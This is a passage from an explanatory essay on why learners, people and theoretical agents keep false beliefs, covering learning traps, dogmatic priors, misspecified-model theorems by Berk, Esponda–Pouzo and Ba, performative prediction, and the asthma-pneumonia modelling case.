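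When the true rate is 0.7, the probability of four failures in a row at the start is 0.3⁴, or 0.8 per cent, so an optimal agent makes the mistake at least that often. For a more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.999, the same argument applies only after seven straight failures, which are rarer but still happen about once in 4,600 attempts.

Stopping is rational here even though it sometimes leaves the agent with a false belief. An option that fails four times in a row is usually bad, and the agent can't tell whether it is actually a good option that got unlucky without using up more tries. Someone who knows the option's true success rate will think the agent gave up too soon, but the agent had to decide without knowing that rate.

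How long to keep testing also depends on how often the choice will come up again, and people seem to understand this. The psychologists Rich and Gureckis found that participants explored an uncertain prospect more when they expected to meet it more often.

### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain wrote of a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards won't sit on a cold one either. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this kind of learning the hot stove effect. Denrell and March argued that learning itself can produce the risk avoidance and resistance to change often seen in people and organisations, which researchers usually attribute to temperament or culture. Anyone who repeats what worked and drops what didn't will abandon some good options after a bad start. The 43 per cent of quitters in the example would look risk-averse, although they only wanted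 the most points.

Errors can survive even if the learner doesn't stop testing completely. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extends the theory to learners who merely sample an option less when they think it is worse. Suppose many people each try an option that pays 70 per cent of the time. Those who succeed on the first try make nine more tries, and those who fail make one more. On average, the first group observes a success rate of 73 per cent and the second 35 per cent. Since 70 per cent of people are in the first group, the overall average is about 62 per cent. It would have been 70 per cent if everyone had made nine more tries.

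The effect is easier to derive in theory than to demonstrate in experiments. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, say that its basic form, with one option whose results vary by chance, has been surprisingly difficult to produce in the laboratory. People often try an option again after a bad result.

*The road not taken* describes an experiment by Harris and colleagues that bears more directly on the effect of success. Participants drew repeatedly from two identical options. The experimenters had presented one of them more often at the beginning, which led participants to believe that the two differed. When draws won points only 25 per cent of the time, participants sampled both options fairly evenly and corrected the mistake. When draws won 75 per cent of the time, participants tended to settle early on one option because frequent success gave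 them little reason to try the other, and the false preference lasted for the whole task.

### Learning traps

People can also get stuck even when outcomes aren't random. In Rich and Gureckis's 2015 experiment, 101 online participants played beekeepers deciding whether to harvest honey from different hives. The cartoon bees at the hives varied in number of legs (two or six), pattern (striped or spotted), number of wings, and whether they had antennae. Two of these four features determined whether the bees stung or gave honey. For one participant, the rule might be that spotted bees with six legs stung and all others gave honey. Honey earned 2 cents, a sting cost 10 cents, and avoiding the hive earned nothing.

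Suppose a spotted, six-legged bee stings a beekeeper, who decides that spotted bees are dangerous. The beekeeper then avoids every spotted bee and harvests from every striped one. Every harvest succeeds without a sting, just as the rule predicts. But the rule is wrong, because spotted bees with two legs are friendly, and by avoiding them the beekeeper gives up a third of the available honey.

One group of participants learned what a bee was like only if they harvested from it. The other group, which got full feedback, also saw what the bees they avoided would have done. After 64 trials, both groups took a test without feedback. The full-feedback group chose correctly 81.5 per cent of the time, against 71.5 per cent for the group that saw only the results of its own harvests. That group's choices also fitted a one-feature rule more closely. The groups did not differ significantly in points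 on the test, partly because a few people in the full-feedback group harvested from nearly every bee and lost points.

Rich and Gureckis gave the same kind of task to a computer model of how people learn categories, and it also settled on a wrong rule. When they gave it the same number of results for bees chosen at random, it learned the correct rule. The model had gone wrong because it had too little data about the bees it avoided, even though it had plenty about the ones it already tended to choose, and not because it had too little data overall.

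Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, found the trap again in further experiments. Psychologists already used the term *learning trap* for a false belief that survives extensive experience. Friendly bees now earned participants 1 point and dangerous ones lost them 3. According to Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021), in *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, fewer than 25 per cent of the participants who saw only the results of their own harvests learned the two-feature rule, while most of those with full feedback did. The finding has held up well. Ostrowski and colleagues repeated Rich and Gureckis's first experiment in 2023 and found that the groups differed by 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 originally.

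Early experience affects who gets trapped. *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps* (Liu, Newell and colleagues, 2025) used bees with three features and controlled the order of the first 24. In one condition, participants met dangerous bees before they had seen one of the friendly types, so a single feature seemed enough to tell dangerous bees from friendly ones. This table gives the share of participants who used each rule on the final test.

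| Feedback | Order of early bees | One-feature rule | Two-feature rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own harvests only | Random | 21.3% | 48% |
| Own harvests only | Meant to cause the trap | 42.7% | 40% |
| Own harvests only | Meant to prevent it | 28.9% | 54% |
| Every bee | Random | 5.3% | 72% |

The misleading order doubled the number of trapped learners. The helpful order, which showed every friendly type before any dangerous one, produced slightly more trapped learners than the random order. When people saw only the results of their own harvests, those who mostly used a one-feature rule finished with an average of 98 points, compared with 123 for those who mostly used the two-feature rule.

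Li and colleagues weakened the trap by reversing the payoffs, so that bees with one combination of features were worth 3 points and all others were worth −1. Participants who saw only their own results were then much more likely to find the two-feature rule. Li and colleagues attribute this to losses making people pay closer attention. A simpler explanation is that a one-feature rule is too pessimistic under the original payoffs and too optimistic under the reversed ones. When it is too pessimistic, people avoid some good bees and never find out that those bees are good. When it is too optimistic, they approach some bad bees, and half of their harvests end in a loss.

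### Attempts to free people

In 2015, Rich and Gureckis simulated two of their ideas for preventing the trap. One gave each bee distinctive extra features so that learners would treat it as an individual. The other hid some features at random so that learners couldn't rely on just one. Neither helped the simulated learners much in an experiment of ordinary length, but both helped after 20 blocks of practice.

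Both remedies worked less well on people. *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning*, by Hayes, Young and colleagues, reports that Rich and Gureckis tried them in 2018, along with adding chance to the outcomes. None of these changes reduced the number of people in the trap, and some made learning worse in general, so that participants failed to identify any of the useful features.

Hayes and colleagues had more success by showing trapped learners somebody else's choices. Of their 174 participants, 32 per cent had settled on a one-feature rule after the first phase. They then watched a simulated player choose which bees to approach, without seeing what that player earned. Nearly 40 per cent of those who watched a player using the correct rule later adopted it. Among those who watched a player using their own wrong rule, 93 per cent kept it. In a second experiment, even watching a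 player who followed a different wrong rule helped people escape. The demonstration may work by getting people to approach bees they had been avoiding, since those who saw an unfamiliar rule approached more of them afterwards.

Even so, most learners who saw the correct rule stayed in the trap. Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025) found something similar in *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps*, and traced much of the difficulty to people failing to work out which rule their partner was using. Children may need less help. When Liquin and Gopnik gave a version of the task to adults and to four- and five-year-olds, the children explored more at the start and fell into the trap less often.

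### Dogmatic priors

A bad experience put off the quitters and the beekeepers, but an ideal reasoner can get stuck without one, as Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and starts by giving each some probability, called its *prior*. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody could build AIXI, because it would need unlimited computation, but its hypotheses include the true environment as long as that environment is computable.

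Leike and Hutter start with an arbitrary policy, even a useless one such as beeping at every door forever. For each environment they add a twin that behaves identically as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever does anything else, the twin cuts its reward to zero permanently. A *dogmatic prior* puts nearly all the probability on the twins. An agent with this prior never departs from the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than a threshold, which Leike and Hutter can set as close to zero as they like. Following the policy can't weaken the agent's expectation of punishment, because each environment and its twin predict the same observations until the agent deviates.

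The prior looks contrived, and it must be extreme to protect every possible policy. A much less extreme prior can protect a reasonably good policy. Suppose a policy earns 0.5 points per turn and departing from it would actually earn 0.9, but the agent thinks departing might instead earn zero forever. It will depart only if it thinks the better outcome has a probability above 0.5/0.9, or about 56 per cent. An agent that considers the two outcomes equally likely will keep following the policy forever, so its belief will never change.

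An agent that acts affects which data it gets, so its prior can permanently influence what it believes. An agent that only makes predictions doesn't have this problem. If it forecasts the weather, it sees the next day's weather whatever it believes, and with enough data the influence of its prior fades.

The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than its expected reward justifies. In 2016 Leike, Tor Lattimore, Laurent Orseau and Hutter analysed Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. In the two-option example, an agent that has seen one failure assigns a 1 in 4 chance that the uncertain option pays more than half the time, so it tries that option on a quarter of its turns. After four straight failures it does so on one turn in 32. It tries the option less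 as the evidence against it grows but never stops, so it eventually learns the truth. A Thompson sampling agent with a dogmatic prior would sooner or later pick a hypothesis without the punishment and disobey. Leike and colleagues proved that the expected performance of a Thompson sampling agent approaches the best possible in every environment it considers.

But the punishment may be real. Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter argued in 2020 that an agent with this kind of guarantee in all computable environments must keep trying things, so if some actions can destroy or disable it, it will eventually take one. The guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current position. An agent that has lost all future reward still meets the guarantee, because the best it could do from there is zero.

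## When no model the learner can consider is true

The quitters and the beekeepers could have found the truth by gathering different evidence, but a learner with a misspecified model will end up believing something false whatever evidence it gathers, because every hypothesis it can consider is false.

### What Bayes' rule does when the truth is missing

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed that a learner whose hypotheses are all false concentrates its probability on whichever one predicts the data best. It can become as confident in that hypothesis as it would be in a true one, without detecting that none of its hypotheses fits.

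The yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose each outcome y occurs with probability p(y), while a hypothesis gives it probability q(y). Then

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) × log(p(y)/q(y))

where the sum runs over all outcomes. The divergence is zero if the hypothesis has every probability right, and positive otherwise. The gap between two hypotheses' divergences is the average amount by which each observation moves the logarithm of the odds between them.

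The door with the worn sensor opens on 6 approaches in 10, but suppose a robot considers only two hypotheses, that it opens on 4 in 10 or on 9 in 10. With natural logarithms, the divergences from the true rate to these hypotheses are about 0.08 and 0.31, so the log odds move towards "4 in 10" by about 0.23 per approach on average. After 20 approaches and 12 openings, a robot that began undecided favours "4 in 10" by about 100 to 1, which makes it 99 per cent sure of a wrong figure. A door that really opened on 4 approaches in 10 would open 12 or more times in 20 only about once in 18 runs. That might be reason to doubt the hypothesis, but Bayes' rule only compares the two hypotheses with each other and doesn't test whether either one fits the data.

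This version of the result assumes independent observations. Cosma Shalizi later found conditions under which beliefs still converge when the observations have complex dependencies and the prior excludes the truth (abstract in Equitable Growth's *Must-read*).

Berk's theorem also leaves open what happens when several hypotheses tie for the best fit. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) answers this for learners that consider a continuous range of possibilities. In one example, a worker whose career has stalled has two explanations that predict exactly the same record. Either she has no ability, in which case her circumstances could be anything, or she has some ability and her circumstances cancel it exactly. Self-blame requires one quantity to take a particular value, while the other explanation requires two. More of the possibilities close to self-blame also fit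 almost as well, so Bayes' rule moves her towards blaming herself. A hundredfold increase in her data makes the other explanation about ten times less probable relative to self-blame.

### When the best fit depends on behaviour

Berk's learner only watches. If the learner also acts, its actions determine which data it sees, and a different policy may make a different hypothesis fit best. The best-fitting hypotheses are then the ones that minimise

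Σ σ(x) × D(true outcomes of x ‖ predicted outcomes of x)

where σ(x) is the share of the time the agent takes action x. In a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, which Esponda and Pouzo introduced, the agent's policy is the best one given its belief, and its belief puts all its probability on the hypotheses that fit best under that policy. A self-confirming equilibrium is the special case in which the fit is perfect. Esponda and Pouzo proved that if behaviour settles down, it settles at a Berk–Nash equilibrium. It need not settle at all, because each action can produce data that make another action look better.

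One of their examples is a monopolist with no costs that sets a price and observes its sales. It assumes that average sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but the true relationship may be curved. If it also correctly assumes that random variation in sales follows a normal distribution with variance 1, the divergence at each price is half the squared error in predicted average sales. The best-fitting line is therefore the ordinary least-squares line, with each price weighted by how often the monopolist charges it.

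Suppose only three prices are possible. At a price of 1 the monopolist sells 10 units on average, at 2 it sells 4, and at 3 it sells 3, because a few loyal customers will pay almost anything. It charges 2 on 90% of days and tests 1 and 3 on 5% each.

| Price | Average sales | Actual revenue | Sales predicted by best line | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 7.75 | 7.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4.25 | 8.50 |
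| 3 | 3 | 9 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

The monopolist thinks 2 is the best price, although it is the worst. It keeps trying every price forever without changing its mind. When it charges 3, it sells on average four times as much as the line predicts, and puts the difference down to luck. Exploring more would not help, because even if it charged all three prices equally often, the best-fitting line would still make 2 look like the best price.

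A shopkeeper who kept a separate average for each price would quickly find the right price from the same sales. Exploration corrects errors that come from missing evidence, but the monopolist already has the evidence. Its error comes from being able to consider only straight lines. Exploring can even make beliefs less stable. Jin notes that in *Active learning with a misspecified prior* (2017), Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack found cases where the beliefs of an agent that cares only about its next payoff settle, but a patient agent's never do.

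### The overconfident agent

People often have a fixed idea of their own ability and explain surprises by their circumstances. In *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (2018), Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack studied where that leads. In a simple version of their model, an agent that puts in effort e produces on average

output = (A + e) × Φ

where A is its ability and Φ, the "fundamental", stands for something outside it, such as market demand. Effort costs e²/2. The true values are A = 1 and Φ = 2, but the agent is certain that its ability is 2 and uses its output to work out Φ.

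One more unit of effort adds Φ to output and costs about e, so the agent sets e equal to what it believes Φ to be. An agent with correct beliefs would choose e = 2, produce 6 and have a payoff of 4 after effort costs.

The overconfident agent also starts at e = 2 and produces 6. With an ability of 2, it reasons, the output should be 4Φ, so Φ must be 1.5. It cuts its effort to 1.5 and produces 5, which it reads as 3.5Φ, so its estimate falls to 1.43. At that effort the estimate falls again, to 1.417. Each cut makes the next estimate lower because the unit of ability that the agent doesn't have makes up a larger part of the output it expects. The process settles where effort and estimate are both √2, or about 1.414. (An agent that pooled all its past output instead of using only the latest would approach the same point more slowly.)

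At that point the agent expects to produce (2 + √2) × √2 and actually produces (1 + √2) × 2. Both equal 4.83, so its payoff is 3.83, as it predicted. It thinks returning to e = 2 would cut its payoff to 3.66, but the payoff would actually rise to 4. The agent is now wrong about both its ability and the market, and the two errors cancel in everything it observes.

Returning to e = 2 now and then would not correct the learner's error. The learner would produce 6 on average instead of the 5.66 it expected, and would conclude that the market was slightly better than it had thought. It cannot conclude that its ability is lower than it believes, because it has ruled that out.

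### Ba's theorem on rival models

What if the agent could consider that its ability is 1? The economist Cuimin Ba (2021), in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, studies agents that use one model but also consider a rival model. The American Economic Review published a later version in 2026.

Each model is a finite set of hypotheses with a prior. The agent updates within both models by Bayes' rule but acts on only one at a time. After every outcome it computes the Bayes factor, which is the probability of all the data so far under the rival model divided by their probability under the initial model. The agent switches to the rival if this ratio exceeds a threshold α > 1, and switches back if it falls below 1/α. A model *persists* against a rival if there is a positive probability that the agent eventually settles on it permanently.

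Ba proves that, given a suitable prior, a model can persist against every possible rival, including the true model, if and only if it supports a self-confirming equilibrium that can absorb the agent's behaviour. An equilibrium can absorb behaviour if an agent using only that model has a positive probability of eventually taking only the equilibrium's actions.

The equilibrium must be self-confirming because an agent whose current model keeps making wrong predictions will eventually switch to a correct rival. The Bayes factor in favor of the rival grows without limit and passes any threshold, so even a stubborn agent, with a high α, switches eventually. In a self-confirming equilibrium, the wrong model predicts the outcomes of the agent's actions as well as the truth does, so the evidence against it stops accumulating.

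If a model cannot persist against the truth, it also cannot persist against some rival model that is only slightly closer to the truth. Shifting each of the model's predictions slightly towards the truth always produces a rival that fits better, unless the agent is in a self-confirming equilibrium.

The condition about absorbing behaviour allows the agent to alternate forever between two actions, provided that both belong to the equilibrium, but some equilibria fail it. *Online Appendix for “Robust Misspecified Models”* (Ba, 2025) gives a case in which one hypothesis fits perfectly but makes two actions look equally good. Two other hypotheses fit equally badly while the agent takes the equilibrium action, so the odds between them wander at random. Whenever the odds favour the hypothesis that supports the other action, the agent switches to that action and leaves the equilibrium again. A simple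 way to rule this out is to check that the equilibrium belief makes every action outside the equilibrium strictly worse. The delivery robot passes this check if it thinks that approaching silently would make it lose a delivery.

### How strong the prior must be

An agent may abandon a wrong model before reaching the equilibrium. The overconfident agent makes poor predictions on the way to √2, and these count in favour of the rival model. Ba shows that, to survive against every rival, a model must assign a prior probability of at least 1/α to the hypotheses that support such an equilibrium. If α is 20, the ratio that the statisticians Kass and Raftery recommend as the standard for strong evidence, the required prior is 5 per cent.

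The reason is easiest to see when the data don't depend on the agent's actions. Suppose a model gives prior probability m to a hypothesis that correctly predicts everything the agent sees. The probability of the data under the model is then at least m times their probability under the truth, so the Bayes factor in favour of the truth never exceeds 1/m. If m is at least 1/α, the agent never switches to the truth. If m is smaller, the other hypotheses in the model eventually lose all their weight, the Bayes factor approaches 1/m, and the agent switches.

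The exact 1/α rule holds only for models without what Ba calls traps. In one of her examples, an agent chooses between two tasks that both succeed half the time. It thinks the risky task succeeds at a rate of 0.5 if the agent is lucky and 0.3 if not, and the safe task at a rate of 0.4 either way. Believing in good luck while choosing the risky task is a self-confirming equilibrium. The agent, however, starts out undecided about its luck and has a switching threshold of only 1.1. A success on its first try strengthens its belief in good luck, but also raises the Bayes factor in favour of the correct model to 1.25, so the agent switches to that model. If its first try fails, it decides it is unlucky and moves to the safe task, where it learns nothing more about its luck. It succeeds there more often than its model predicts, so it eventually switches models anyway.

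When data don't depend on the learner's actions, a correct rival eventually beats a wrong model, whatever the threshold. Suppose the robot with only the "4 in 10" hypothesis just watches the door, and the rival model has the correct rate of 6 in 10. The expected log Bayes factor grows by 0.08 per observation, so it reaches the logarithm of the threshold of 20 after about 37 approaches. In the overconfidence example, the agent's own choice of effort keeps the correct rival from winning.

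Ba also considers agents that keep most of their assumptions when they change models. If the monopolist compares its line only with slightly different ones, it may keep a model that predicts badly, as long as it reaches a Berk–Nash equilibrium at which no nearby line does better. The condition that guarantees this is slightly stronger than a lower divergence. Similarly, an investor who assumes that all shares have the same average return and move independently might keep that model if she reconsiders only their volatility, but drop it if she also asks whether their average returns differ.

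### Overconfidence, underconfidence and pessimism

Agents in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* can go wrong by overestimating or underestimating their own ability. Ba finds that overconfidence is more likely than underconfidence to persist when the agent also considers rival models. Her theorem assumes a finite set of actions, so to apply it to the worked example, let effort come in whole units. The agent that puts its ability at 2 can settle at effort 1, where it infers that Φ is 4/3. It expects a payoff of 3.5 at effort 1 and 3.33 at effort 2, although effort 2 would actually yield 4. A rival model with the right ability predicts the same output at effort 1, so the output the agent sees there doesn't favor the rival.

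By contrast, an agent that puts its ability at 0.3 does not settle on one level of effort. At effort 2 it produces more than it expected, attributes the difference to the market by inferring a Φ of 2.61, and moves up to effort 3. There it infers a Φ of 2.42, which makes effort 2 look better, so it moves back. Because no single value of Φ fits both levels of effort, evidence for a rival model with the right ability keeps growing until the agent switches to it.

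When an overconfident agent cuts its effort, its estimate of the market falls further, which gives it a reason to cut again, but when an underconfident agent raises its effort, its estimate falls, which gives it a reason to stop raising it. Ba shows that, under conditions this example meets, any degree of overconfidence can persist against nearby rival models, while underconfidence can persist only if its degree lies within one of several separate ranges.

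The difference may be modest, and it is a weaker asymmetry than "overconfidence lasts and underconfidence corrects itself". In the example, underconfidence fails for believed abilities between 0.2 and 0.4. An agent that puts its ability at 0.1 settles at effort 3, and one that puts it at 0.5 settles at effort 2, which is the right effort even though its belief is wrong. If effort could take any value, every underconfident agent in this example could settle too. Ba's appendix shows that for any set of separate effort levels, the total length of the ranges where underconfidence fails stays above some positive minimum.

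*Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, finds that very pessimistic investors are more likely to stay wrong about the stock market than very optimistic ones. Pessimists keep their money in safe alternatives and see nothing that contradicts their beliefs, while optimists trade in the market and gradually learn what it is like. The agents that gave up on the better of two options were stuck in the same way, but Ba's pessimists stay out of the market even when they have a correct model to compare with their own.

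### How a wrong model can replace a right one

A correct model always supports a self-confirming equilibrium of the required kind, so it can also persist. But its prior may be spread over more possibilities than a crude model's, which lowers its Bayes factor relative to the crude model.

Ba illustrates this with readers who choose among a left-wing, a neutral and a right-wing news outlet. In reality, half of all news stories are good for the left. The outlets select stories so that the share that is good for the left is 60 per cent at the left-wing outlet, 50 per cent at the neutral one and 40 per cent at the right-wing one. A reader with the correct model knows how the outlets select stories and allows that the world may favour the left, the right or neither. A reader with the crude model assumes that the world favours either the left or the right, and underestimates how selective the outlets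 are. Readers prefer the outlet that matches their view of the world.

Someone with the crude model who reads the left-wing outlet finds that 60 per cent of its stories are good for the left, exactly as the model predicts for a left-favouring world. Reading the right-wing outlet confirms the opposite belief just as well. Both hypotheses in the crude model support a self-confirming equilibrium, so all of its prior counts towards the required 1/α, and the model can persist against any rival from any starting point. The correct model meets the requirement only if the reader initially gives the balanced world a probability of at least 1/α. Otherwise, the crude model has some chance of permanently replacing it. Ba adds in an appendix that this chance approaches certainty as the reader's prior moves towards either extreme.

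Considering more rivals does not necessarily help. Suppose there are 30 equally likely outcomes, and for each one a rival model predicts it with near certainty under the agent's current action. One of those rivals will have predicted whichever outcome occurs first, so an agent with a threshold of 20 will drop even the true model after a single observation. In Ba's example, the new model then leads the agent to take an action for which all the models make the same prediction, so it never gets evidence that would return it to the true model. Setting the threshold above the number of rivals restores her original result.

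The result also depends on how the agent scores its models. The Bayes factor averages over each model's prior. If the agent instead scores each model by whichever of its hypotheses fits best in hindsight, flexible rivals gain a large advantage. Ba's appendix shows that under this rule, when outcomes vary continuously or rivals can contain any number of hypotheses, no model can persist against every rival, whatever the threshold. The rule therefore makes the true model easier to dislodge as well as wrong ones.

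### Selection by payoff and by attention

A market may select models by how much money they make, rather than by how well they fit the data as Ba's agents do. In *Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2020), each generation learns from the previous generation's data, and models that lead to better actions spread. A wrong model can then survive against a rival that fits the data better but leads to worse actions.

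The monopolist's three prices show how this could happen. Suppose most sellers believe they lose 6 sales each time they raise the price by 1. They charge 1, which is the best price, and make 10. One sale in ten happens at another price by mistake, equally often at 2 and 3. A newcomer who fits a line of any slope to their records gets a better fit, with about 4 sales lost for each increase of 1. This line predicts revenue of almost 12 at a price of 2, so the newcomer charges 2 and makes 8. The sellers with the worse-fitting model earn more and stay in business.

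Wrong models can also have an advantage when agents compete. In *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, He and Libgober (2020) construct one that resembles an illusion of control, in which players think that the result depends only on their own strategy. Against correctly informed opponents, this model can lead players to act as if they had committed to a favourable strategy in advance. He and Libgober also find that a model can do poorly when few players hold it and well when many do, because its holders learn different things from playing against each other. In that case, a model's success is evidence about who else uses it as well as about whether it is true.

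Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein describe another way for errors to last in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (2020). Their agents pay attention only to the data that their current model treats as relevant to their decisions, so they can stay wrong even though they have a correct alternative in mind and receive data that don't depend on what they do. For example, a delivery robot that thinks only sound matters might record the length and pitch of every beep but not its own distance from the door. Its camera would capture the door opening at two metres every time, but the robot would not learn from this because it didn't record the distance. Unlike Ba's agents, who use all their data and stay wrong because of how they act, these agents would stay wrong even if they only watched.

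An agent might protect itself by suspecting that all its models are wrong, but its suspicion may fade when things go well. In Lanzani's *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (2025), the agent hedges against the possibility that it has left out the true model, and worries less when a model has explained past observations well. The overconfident agent at √2 would have little to worry about, since all its recent predictions were right. Lanzani finds that an agent with this kind of concern can move in cycles as the concern rises and falls with the evidence. An agent too willing to blame chance for what it can't explain ends up in a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

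### How far the theorems apply to real learners

Ba's theorem describes an unusually careful learner, which keeps complete records, compares its model with a specific rival after every outcome, and acts forever in an environment whose rules never change. Few real learners meet any of these conditions. A program that learns from reward alone, by the policy-gradient update described earlier, doesn't score models by their predictions. A language model agent may see only a few dozen outcomes before its task ends. The theorem shows that careful comparison with the truth is not always enough to correct a wrong model, but a less careful learner could still escape an error by accident, for instance by taking an action it considers a mistake.

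"Can persist" is also a weak claim. It means that the probability of persisting is above zero, and Ba leaves open how large it is. The theorem does not predict that even one in a hundred overconfident agents will stay overconfident.

The theorem requires every model to give some probability to anything that can happen, so the agent can always treat a surprise as bad luck. Some agents that play ARC-AGI-3 games write their world models as programs that make exact predictions. A single failed prediction refutes such a program, which makes errors about actions the agent has taken much easier to find. The program can still be wrong about actions the agent has never tried.

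The theory applies less directly to neural networks than to the robot or the monopolist. Ba assumes a finite list of hypotheses, while a network's weights vary continuously and many different settings make the same predictions. Jin's extension covers this case and applies to agents that act on the predictions of a network such as a large language model. But it assumes that the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which ordinary training at best approximates.

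It is also hard to say what a language model cannot consider. Opus 4.7 never worked out in ka59 that a click switches characters, but its training data surely included descriptions of other games with that mechanic, and a different prompt might have brought it up. Its false theory may have lasted because it didn't consider the right one in time, rather than because it couldn't. The monopolist, in contrast, would never consider a curve, however much sales data it had.

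Finally, Ba's agents don't run experiments to find out which model is right. She shows that her main theorems still hold for agents that explore to learn within their current model, although such exploration makes self-confirming equilibria harder to sustain. An agent that expected to compare models later might choose actions for which the models predict different results, such as working at effort 2 for a month to see whether output matches the current model's forecast or the rival model's. Ba conjectures that fewer wrong models would survive if such agents were more patient.

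## When acting on a model changes the data used to judge it

The monopolist chose which prices to observe, but its beliefs did not affect how customers would respond to each price. Many predictions, however, affect what they predict. If a bank expects an applicant to default, it charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. When the bank later compares its forecasts with its loan records, its pessimism about that applicant looks justified.

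Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the bank example in *Performative Prediction* and call such predictions *performative*. A prediction can also defeat itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) mention traffic forecasts in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the research that followed. If a service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and make it busier.

### Performative stability

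Write D(θ) for the data that result when people act on model θ, and Loss(θ′, D) for the average error of model θ′ on data D. A model θ is *performatively stable* if

Loss(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Loss(θ′, D(θ)) for every alternative θ′

and *performatively optimal* if

Loss(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Loss(θ′, D(θ′)) for every alternative θ′.

To test whether θ is stable, we evaluate every alternative on data that θ produced. Testing whether θ is optimal requires evaluating each alternative on the data it would produce itself, which we can't collect until we deploy that alternative.

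An example adapted from a coin-tossing problem in Perdomo and colleagues' paper shows how the two differ. A video site forecasts whether each visitor will finish a film. Half the visitors are fans of the genre. If the site forecast 50 per cent for everybody, 70 per cent of fans and 30 per cent of the others would finish. But the site promotes the film more to people with higher forecasts, so each 10-point change in a forecast moves the actual rate 2 points in the same direction.

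The site's first model forecasts 70 per cent for fans, and 74 per cent finish. Retrained on that result, it forecasts 74 per cent, and 74.8 per cent finish. The process settles on a stable model that forecasts 75 per cent for fans and, by the same steps, 25 per cent for the others. If a finished film counts as 1 and an unfinished one as 0, this model's average squared error is 0.1875.

A model that forecast 83.3 per cent for fans and 16.7 per cent for the others would have a lower error, 0.1833, even though only 76.7 per cent of fans would finish. Its exaggerated forecasts would push the two groups' behaviour further apart and closer to certain, which makes it easier to predict. Retraining would not lead the site to this model, because its forecasts have a higher error, 0.1944, on the stable model's data. If the site deployed it anyway, the next round of retraining would pull the forecasts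 back towards 75 and 25 per cent.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide such a change into learning (fitting the current data) and steering (making the data easier to predict). The exaggerated model loses 0.0069 on learning and gains 0.0111 on steering. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never provide evidence against it. "Optimal" in this theory only means easiest to predict, so visitors may be no better off.

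The stable forecast is also true, since 75 per cent of fans do finish. But the belief that 75 per cent would finish whatever the site showed them is self-confirming, meaning that it is correct under the site's current policy but wrong about others.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function curves steeply enough. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops these conditions for learners that minimise regret, meaning that over time they do about as well as the best single model would have in hindsight. But a stable or accurate model need not be a good one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) finds that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions shape the data, but that these predictions are often undesirable.

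These results usually assume that the learner sees every outcome. A bank sees repayments only from the people it lends to, so it also lacks data on the loans it never made. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on observed cases can mislead the learner and undermine the guarantee of convergence.

### Asthma and pneumonia

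In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how one program learned from patient records that people with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. Asthmatic patients did die less often than other patients, because doctors considered them to be in danger and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well.

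The doctors correctly believed that asthma is dangerous, but acting on that belief produced records that seemed to refute it. A hospital that took the records at face value would send asthmatic patients home without the treatment that had kept earlier ones alive.

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one set of patients, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so random guessing scores 0.5. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma rule. They could have corrected that, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care and looked low-risk as a result. The researchers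 chose logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma rule but let them correct it by changing one number.

Caruana and colleagues found the asthma pattern again in 14,199 patient records, using a newer method whose workings people can read. Their model also counted chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, and the researchers suspected the same cause. The model had an AUC of 0.858 on 4,352 held-out patients. A test like that can't expose the error, because its patients received the same kind of care as those in the training data.

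The pattern comes from real-world data, but the harm is a prediction, because no hospital used the networks to decide whom to admit. The explanation for the pattern also rests on the doctors' judgement. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk by Caruana, reports that the doctors thought hospitals had "probably" admitted most asthmatic patients at once and had "possibly" sent them to intensive care. They also thought asthmatic patients had probably noticed breathing trouble and sought help sooner.

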